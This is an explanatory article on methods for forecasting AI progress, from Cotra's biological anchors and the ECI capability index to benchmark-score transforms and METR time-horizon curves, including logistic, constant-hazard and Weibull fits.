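He chose the logistic curve because it is the simplest one that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that once AI does more than half the work, each further unit of progress automates a constant fraction of what is left. Under this curve, f never reaches 100%, so the forecast depends on where the milestone is set. At the midpoint of 1/v and constant 13-fold growth, f takes another two and a half years to go from 99% to 99.9%.

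Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. He would like to backtest the model on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably infeasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. The date of 99% automation depends on the upper half of the curve, and even a good measurement of the share of research automated today would cover only the lower half.

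### How the forecasts moved

| Model and inputs | Milestone | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | TAI | 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | TAI | 2040 |
| Cotra's threshold distribution with superforecasters' inputs | TAI | About 2090 |
| Takeoff model, Davidson's original inputs | AGI | 2040 |
| Takeoff model, updated inputs | AGI | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE, median inputs | AGI | 2034 |
| Kwa, 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 |

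The dates are not fully comparable because the milestones differ and because the 2034 date for GATE comes from setting every input to its median, which may not give the median of the model's possible dates.

The 2090 figure is the cleanest comparison because the threshold distribution stayed the same. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* runs Cotra's model with forecasts from a tournament of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but far lower spending and a compute price that halves only about every four years. Changing only the path of the index moved the median by about 40 years.

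AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have both since progressed faster than the takeoff model predicted, and that updating the model with the new data moves its median from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

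A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate of effective compute matters. Suppose the largest training run's compute has grown fourfold a year since GPT-3, and that Kwa's fivefold annual gain in software efficiency applied throughout. Effective compute in 2026 would then be about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in Cotra's terms, past the median of her short-horizon anchor. On the same approximate curves, about 22% of her threshold distribution lies below that level, and those thresholds are ruled out because TAI has not arrived. Another year of 20-fold growth would take F from 22% to 31%. The chance of TAI in that year would be (31 − 22)/(100 − 22), or about 12%, more than three times the figure for 2051 in her original forecast.

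The fivefold rate is a guess about early 2026, and extending it back to 2020 is a further assumption. If algorithms instead improved at Cotra's slower rate, effective compute in 2026 would be thousands of times lower.

### Do the anchors constrain the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, makes the most sweeping criticism of the method in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", an attack on Cotra's report. He argues that the computation done by brains or by evolution is a poor guide to how much an AI needs, because engineers will build AI by different methods. The right algorithm might need far less compute, and nobody can estimate from biology how much less. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, recounts the debate that followed.

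The spread of the anchors supports him. Their medians cover 13 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on weights that Cotra set by judgement. She put an 80% chance on the long-horizon anchor, or one of the four that need less compute, being enough, but wrote that she could see how someone might put it near one in three. If the weights of those five anchors shrink proportionally to that level and the evolution anchor takes the difference, the chance of TAI by 2050 falls from 48% to about 21% on the approximate curves.

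Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will develop TAI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses sceptics raise but defends the anchors as limits on plausible dates. The best example is the evolution anchor. Cotra's model gives roughly a 50% chance of TAI this century even with all the weight on that anchor, so anyone who accepts that engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection has a reason to reject very late dates.

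This reply works better for the upper limit than for the lower one. The evidence against very low compute requirements is that companies have already used that much compute without producing TAI, and this evidence doesn't depend on biology. Between the two limits, the anchors provide places to put probability but don't determine how much to put at each.

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's 2020 post introducing the report, argued that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use the framework by moving the threshold distribution towards higher compute and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This is a good defence of how the framework converts a compute requirement into a date, but the requirement itself still has to come from somewhere else.

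Epoch AI's Direct Approach tries to derive the compute requirement from language models. Researchers measure a model's errors in predicting text as its loss. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as compute grows, approaching a floor set by the unpredictability of the text. The gap between a model's loss and this floor measures how much its writing differs, per word, from human writing. A reader trying to tell whether a machine wrote a text gathers evidence in proportion to the text's length times the gap, so if the gap halves, the reader needs a text twice as long.

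The forecaster then chooses a text length, such as that of a scientific paper, over which a model indistinguishable from a human author could presumably do the author's work. The length determines how small the gap must be, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that gap. If the gap shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.15), for example, matching humans over a text ten times as long takes nearly five million times as much compute. Uncertainty about the right length and about how much real readers miss gives a probability distribution over the compute required, and the rest of the calculation follows Cotra's report.

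The Direct Approach uses measurements of AI where Cotra uses estimates of brains, but its compute requirement is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. A model could automate research even if anyone could recognise its writing as a machine's. Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make them more useful without reducing prediction loss.

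## From a general capability score to a benchmark score

Training that rewards a model for completing tasks may not lower its prediction loss, but it does raise its scores on tests made of such tasks. An index built from test scores, such as the ECI, therefore reflects the gain, whatever produced it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula that links the ECI to scores on particular benchmarks. If the milestone is a benchmark score, a forecaster can fit the transform to data instead of choosing it by judgement.

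### The formula behind the ECI

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do some of them is close to being able to do them all.

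C is a model's latent capability, a single score that nobody can observe directly. Ho and colleagues estimated every C, D and α at once from 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the values that minimise the squared gaps between actual and expected scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can compare a 2023 model with a 2025 model even if they have no benchmark in common.

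Educational testers use a very similar method, item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams, but they fit it to answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues use average scores instead because results for individual questions are not available for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index.

The data do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their expected scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%. The published ECI uses a different zero and unit, and one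 unit of C equals roughly 24 ECI points. Epoch AI refits the index whenever new results come in, which can slightly shift the values of models whose results have not changed. A threshold distribution over the index is therefore tied to a particular version.

For a forecast, a benchmark's slope matters as much as its difficulty. In data from 2023 to 2025, the capability of the best models at each date rose by about 0.55 units a year. The table extends that trend from GPT-5 and applies it to two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 3.

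| Years after GPT-5 | Capability | Expected score, slope 4 | Expected score, slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 20% | 37% |
| 1 | 3.20 | 69% | 57% |
| 2 | 3.75 | 95% | 75% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 99% | 88% |

Suppose the milestone is a score of 90%. The formula reaches 90% when α(C − D) is 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, so the threshold is

T = D + 2.2/α.

The threshold T is 3.55 for the steep benchmark and 4.46 for the shallow one, which puts the milestone 1.6 and 3.3 years after GPT-5, respectively. A forecaster who is unsure of the difficulty D and the slope α has a distribution over T instead of a single value. For example, the forecaster might know that the slope is 4 but give the difficulty a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.3. One year after GPT-5, the central forecast for the score is 69%, but the chance that the score has reached 90% is only 12%. A year later,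 that chance is 75%.

### Benchmarks that no model can do yet

Forecasters care most about new benchmarks, whose difficulty estimates are the least reliable. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat, low part of the curve. A score near zero rules out a low difficulty but is compatible with almost any high one.

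Such scores carry little information. In an invented example, a model with a capability of 2.3 answers one question out of 100 correctly, and a model with a capability of 2.6 answers three. The curve through these two points has a slope of 3.7 and a difficulty of 3.5. If the better model had answered two questions instead of three, the slope would be 2.3 and the difficulty 4.3, so a single question changes the difficulty by more than a year of progress. If difficulty estimates are too high, as Ho and colleagues suspect, forecasts based on them will tend to predict that models will reach high scores on new benchmarks later than they actually do.

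A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well as the logistic curve. When Ho and colleagues tested both forms on scores left out of the fitting, the line explained 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%. The two forms differ most near the ends. Under the line, a benchmark score stays at exactly 0% until capability reaches some value, whereas under the logistic curve small gains always come before large ones. Neither form accounts for guessing, which yields about 25% on questions with four options, or for faulty questions, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

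### From capability to time horizon

A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues also translated their scale into METR's time horizons, which come from success rates on software tasks of different lengths. Their map is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-5, 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20, so the map gives a time horizon of e^5.20, or about 181 minutes. METR's own estimate has changed over time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives METR's 2025 estimate of about 137 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, gave 214. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026) lists 203 later that month. The map's estimate is a third above the 2025 figure and 15% below the January one, and both gaps are smaller than the shift caused by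 METR's change of tasks.

Ho and colleagues fitted the map to a random 60% of the AI models for which they had both numbers and checked it on the other 40%. It had an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to do the same. But a random split puts old and new models in both groups, so it mostly tests how well the map works between known models. Forecasters need to know how well it works beyond the best model so far, and a split by release date would have come closer to testing that.

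Time horizon grows exponentially with capability, so small differences in capability become large differences in time horizon. One extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40, and a year of progress at 0.55 units multiplies it by 7.6. The exponential also magnifies uncertainty about a model's present capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the time horizons at the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 2.6.

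Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They do not define a week, but their formula reproduces both ends of the interval only with calendar weeks of 168 hours. The forecast is therefore about 2,860 hours, or 71 working weeks of 40 hours. A reader who assumes working weeks would understate it by a factor of 4.2, which is more than eight months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues project.

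The choice of data matters even more than the unit. The main forecast uses models from 2023 onwards, and its time horizon of 17 weeks suggests a capability of about 4.5 in October 2028. When Ho and colleagues include the sparser results from earlier years, the trend slows from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year and the forecast drops to about 3.8, which corresponds to a time horizon of roughly 210 hours, or about five working weeks. AI would reach the milestone "a time horizon of one working year" before October 2028 under the main forecast, but well after it under the lower one.

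### Testing the map on newer models

By December 2025, Epoch AI had used the ECI to predict time horizons for three recent models. Mordi, in Aigazine, reported predictions of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, from a fit with an R² of 0.92. Donahue lists METR's measured values as 3.7, 5.9 and 4.9 hours, respectively. All three predictions were within a factor of two, but the model with the highest prediction had the lowest measured value. METR's intervals are wide enough to include two of the predictions and nearly the third, so a fit with an R² of 0.92 across many generations of models can still rank models from the same period wrongly.

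Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a harder test because its capability score was well above those of earlier models. Anthropic had built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and published the scores as a plot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, takes the scores from that plot and fits a straight line relating them to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizons. A follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, revises the predictions because Anthropic had recalculated its index, apparently from 11 evaluations instead of 25.

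Donahue tried several curves on the scores that developers had published for 19 models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the size of the jump, scaled up the 12-hour horizon of the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Prediction for Claude Mythos Preview | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, straight line | 15.9 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Donahue, quadratic curve | 27.1 hours | 4.3 hours |
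| Donahue, cubic curve | 7.7 hours | Not given |
| Anthropic's index, original values | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Anthropic's index, revised values | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | 87 hours | Not given |
| METR's measurement of an early version | Above 16 hours, too long to measure reliably | 3.1 hours |

Donahue's three curves all fit the 19 known models closely, with R² values between 0.946 and 0.978. The cubic fits best, but it predicts a shorter horizon for the next model than Opus 4.6 already had, which Donahue attributes to overfitting. A close fit to past models is therefore a poor guide to which curve to use for the next one. The R² values also don't reflect the uncertainty in the horizon measurements. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the fit, runs from about 5 to 66 hours.

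METR could not settle the question at 50% reliability, because its longest task takes people 30 hours and very few take more than 16. At 80% reliability it measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, far below the 5.5 hours predicted from Anthropic's index and close to the prediction from Donahue's straight line. But METR tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic's index value describes the version launched on 7 April. If time horizons double every four months, a version two months older would have a horizon about 30% shorter, which would explain most of the gap to the revised prediction of 4.6 hours. The follow-up post also cites a UK AI Security Institute analysis that found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. Until METR measures the launch version, its result is weak evidence against the map.

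### Predicting benchmark scores from a date

Forecasting next year's benchmark score also requires a forecast of the index. The usual approach derives from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Earlier scaling laws came from training a series of models of increasing size, but Ruan and colleagues used published results for existing models. They put the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of benchmark scores that explain most of the variation. The first component explained about 80% of the variation. Within a family of similar models, such components rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and an S-shaped curve then converts them into a score on a given benchmark.

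Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of this idea. Two are one-step methods, which fit a logistic curve relating the benchmark score to either the model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. The other four are two-step methods, which fit a straight line relating one of those inputs to a general capability score, then a logistic curve relating that score to the benchmark score. The capability score is either the first principal component or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

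The straight line was fitted only to frontier models, because the aim was to predict the best available performance. The logistic curve was fitted to all models, on the assumption that capability and score are related in the same way for frontier models as for others.

Their backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root mean squared error for frontier models in percentage points.

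| Capability score used in between | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Going through a capability score cut the error by between a quarter and a third when the input was the release date. It helped much less when the input was training compute, and going through Elo increased the error. The release date may work better because it reflects improvements in both algorithms and compute, whereas the compute figure covers only the first phase of training. However, few models are at the frontier at any time, and some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the table gives little evidence about errors a year or more ahead.

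Pimpale and colleagues used the date and Elo for their forecasts, because Elo ratings exist for almost every frontier model. They predicted scores on three benchmarks that require a model to act over many steps: SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (machine learning research, where a human expert scores 1). They made separate forecasts for models run with a simple program around them (low elicitation) and with the best public programs (high elicitation).

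| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date for a strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates in the last column assume high elicitation, except for RE-Bench. To get the intervals, Pimpale and colleagues redrew their data at random 10,000 times, refitted both steps each time, and recorded when each refitted forecast reached the target score. The share of forecasts that reach the score by a given date gives a probability of reaching the milestone by then. This probability includes the uncertainty from having few data points, but assumes that the line is straight and the curve logistic.

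The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026 was about six points too high. The highest developer-reported score in Donahue's table before Mythos Preview is 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, a month after the forecast's central date for reaching 90%. That is a good result for a method with two fitted lines and no theory of how models improve, but it is one outcome on one benchmark.

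The low-elicitation forecast put the same 90% in January 2028, almost two years later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems with the simple program and 62% with the best public one. The capability score describes the model alone, so a milestone defined as a benchmark score also has to specify what software and how much computation the model may use.

### Smooth progress and sudden scores

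What a model can do may change suddenly even when its capability index rises steadily. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task with a probability of 0.9^50, or 0.5%. At 99% per step, the probability is 61%. If success per step follows a logistic curve with a slope of 4, going from 90% to 99% requires a capability increase of 0.6 units, which would take about 13 months at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

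| Capability gained | Success on one step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.15 | 94% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 97% | 19% |
| 0.45 | 98% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 99% | 61% |

A score that counts only finished tasks would show almost no progress for a long time and then rise 60 points in about a year, while a score that gives credit for each correct step would rise from 90% to 99% over the same period.

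Researchers have argued over how to interpret such patterns since 2022, when results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, showed sudden jumps in performance on some tasks. A paper by Wei and colleagues the same year described these jumps as "emergent abilities". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps depend heavily on the choice of measure, and that a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another.

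Their argument explains the second and third columns of the table, but the jump still matters. A company that needs the whole task done gains nothing from 45 correct steps out of 50. For a milestone of this kind, the all-or-nothing measure is the right one, and the smooth measure is useful as an early warning. The smooth measure has to be precise, though, because per-step success rates of 97% and 98% would be hard to tell apart in a small test, yet they imply success rates of 22% and 36% on the whole task.

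Real tasks are also less fragile than the example, since a model can notice and correct a mistake. Failures don't look like independent slips either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so success depended largely on the task. If different tasks become feasible at different levels of capability, the average score on a large benchmark rises gradually, even though each task may go from failure to success quite abruptly.

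According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) found that training compute predicts the aggregate score on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks. A 2025 paper by Schaeffer and others, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, also found that predictability depends on the measure. A milestone defined by one specific ability is therefore harder to forecast from an index than one defined by a high average across many abilities.

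Even averages do not always follow a logistic curve. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview score 168, 177 and 187 on Donahue's version of the index, and 80.9%, 80.8% and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. No single logistic curve is flat over the first nine index points and then rises by 13 percentage points over the next ten. The index can also start rising faster. Ho and colleagues note that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because models trained to reason at length before answering arrived just then. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has since risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training.

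### One score or several

All these transforms assume that a single number can describe an AI model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but ask whether it is still useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explains 81% of the variation on average. The remaining errors vary systematically by model family. Claude models do better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken, while Gemini models do better than expected on GeoBench. Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second component of ability, which it named "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

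Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers inflate the index by training for particular tests. They compared benchmarks on which at least one major developer had reported a result with benchmarks on which none had. Capability scores were 0.12 units higher on the first group, but randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size.

A 2026 version of the ECI with four axes tests the single score more directly. It assigns each AI model four abilities, and each benchmark a difficulty and a weight for each ability. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the weighted sum of its abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks that require action, and older question-answering tests. This version predicts scores left out of the fitting much better than a one-axis version does. It also places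 human test-takers on the same scales, where the best models are above every human group on scientific knowledge but still below human experts on abstract puzzles, a pattern that no single score can represent.

The evidence that one axis is too few is stronger than the evidence for these particular four. Fitting four axes takes more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until the model builders assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the forecast dates for overtaking them by months or years.

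A narrower index may be enough for a milestone in a single field. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, the mathematics score is the better guide to a mathematical milestone.

A milestone that needs several abilities at once is harder to forecast. Both the single score and the four-axis version add up results, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That may not be true of automating a whole job. Suppose a job requires two abilities, and a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching the required level in each by 2028. The chance that it reaches both by then is 25% if the two events are independent, and 50% if they always happen together. An index that merges the two abilities into one number can't be used to tell which case is closer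 to the truth.

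## From a time horizon to the chance of completing a task

METR, which introduced the time horizon in March 2025, measures it mostly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it covers a narrower range of abilities than the ECI. Even for these tasks, a forecaster who knows that a model's 50% horizon is four hours needs a curve relating success to task length to estimate how often the model completes a ten-minute task or a two-day one. Researchers have proposed several curves. They nearly agree close to the 50% horizon, but the task lengths they give for 99% reliability can differ by a factor of ten or more.

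### METR's logistic curve

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis, reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those. AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act, then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

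For each AI model, METR fits the curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the logistic link function applied to the logarithm of task length, reversed so that it falls from 1 to 0. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives each task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones.

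Solving for t gives the task length at which the model succeeds with probability p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so a model with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. For a model with a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

These probabilities are averages over tasks of a given length, and METR's GPT-5 results showed that success depends largely on the particular task. If repeated attempts at the same task were independent and METR's kind of curve gave the right chance for each, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. With independent attempts at 50%, trying twice would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. The actual gain is smaller because a second attempt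 adds nothing on a task that the model always fails.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty for people, not how long an agent can work alone, a misreading that METR tried to correct in January 2026. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. This is a hazard rate along the length of a task, and is separate from the hazard of a milestone arriving. It gives

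p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h),

the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work by carrying on.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success probability p is h × ln p/ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore 32% of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 15%, and the 99% horizon is 1.5%.

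Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was therefore 25% of the 50% horizon, close to the 32% an exponential curve predicts, given the noise in the data. This evidence was suggestive, but Ord did not run a formal test of the fit.

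Human results already departed from a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% chance at 12 hours, but their actual success rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve averages over people of different ability. The most able people account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the combined curve falls more slowly than a constant hazard would predict, even if each person's hazard is constant.

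### A hazard that falls during the task

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for lifetimes when the hazard changes with age. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

p(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k).

If the shape, k, is 1, this is Ord's curve. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. When k is 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the distance into the task doubles.

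Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and for people. They were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the fits estimate two correlated parameters from limited data, and weaker models fail so early that their k is hard to estimate.

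In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord conceded on 4 February 2026 that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He was convinced because k, the Weibull curve's shape parameter, was significantly below 1 for every model. A closer fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve includes his constant-hazard curve as a special case and so can always fit at least as well.

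He conceded more than he had to about how agents behave. He had noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that tasks may differ in how hard they are per minute, and that averaging over them would make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes 56% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across the suite, it would complete 31% of four-hour tasks (56% squared), but it actually completes 41%, because most of the four-hour tasks it completes are the easier ones. The hazard falls across the suite even though it is constant within each task. The 83% of unanimous results suggest that tasks do differ greatly in difficulty, so Hamilton's curve is weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

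METR's logistic curve also has a falling hazard whenever its slope is 1 or less, so the finding doesn't count against it. Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull fits for 14 AI models, and each curve was better for seven. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible to him before he saw the data.

### What the curves imply at high reliability

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite. The 80% horizon is therefore about 9% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% under a constant hazard and 15% under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. Both horizons come from METR's fitted logistic curve, so their ratio only restates that curve's slope, about 0.58, and can't show which of the three curves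 fits best. Testing that would require comparing the curves with the raw passes and failures.

Every row of the table has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the other values are calculated. The last row uses the Weibull shape that also gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 4 minutes | 3% |
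| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 44 minutes | 13 minutes | 15 seconds | 16% |
| METR's logistic, slope 0.58 | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 seconds | 28% |
| Weibull, shape 0.48 | 27 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 seconds | 22% |

Under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the 99% horizon is 0.09% of the 50% horizon. The bottom two rows are identical at 50% and 80% but differ almost threefold at 99%. The gap is larger when each curve is fitted separately. Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is then a twentieth of the logistic one, and calls horizons at that reliability "deeply uncertain".

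None of the figures in the 99% column is a measurement. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around one in ten thousand would take more than 10,000 tasks. The human fit is also a reason for caution, because its shape of 0.37 and 50% horizon of an hour and a half imply a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds, which is too short to be a task.

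The curve's shape also determines how long users must wait for higher reliability. In METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, about every seven months. Ord notes that this happens if the hazard shrinks by the same factor at every point in a task, which leaves the curve's shape unchanged. The horizon at each higher reliability level then trails the 50% horizon by a fixed number of doublings. For 99% reliability, the lag is about six doublings under a constant hazard and ten under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. If horizons double every four months, a model that completes half of all four-hour tasks would be followed by one that completes 99% of them two years later under the constant hazard, or nearly three and a half years later under the Weibull curve.

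### How modelling choices move the horizon

On 3 March 2026, METR removed a mistaken penalty on steep slopes that had made every fitted curve shallower than the data warranted. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's 50% horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% only at longer tasks, which lengthens that horizon. A shallower curve also tends to shorten the 80% horizon. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to a review of modelling choices that METR published later that month. The Opus 4.5 figures above predate the correction, so the penalty may account for part of the gap between 27 minutes and nearly five hours.

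The logistic curve has a similar problem. It gives a capable model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so a few such failures make the best-fitting slope much shallower. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The better results nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours, but lowered its 50% horizon, the headline measure, from 12 hours to 9.

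METR tried about a dozen other curves, including the Weibull and several that follow the data without a fixed formula. Across reasonable choices, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR also left out each family of similar tasks in turn and predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models gave the best predictions. However, a shared slope makes the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons the same for every model, so this method cannot show an unusual ratio like that of Opus 4.5.

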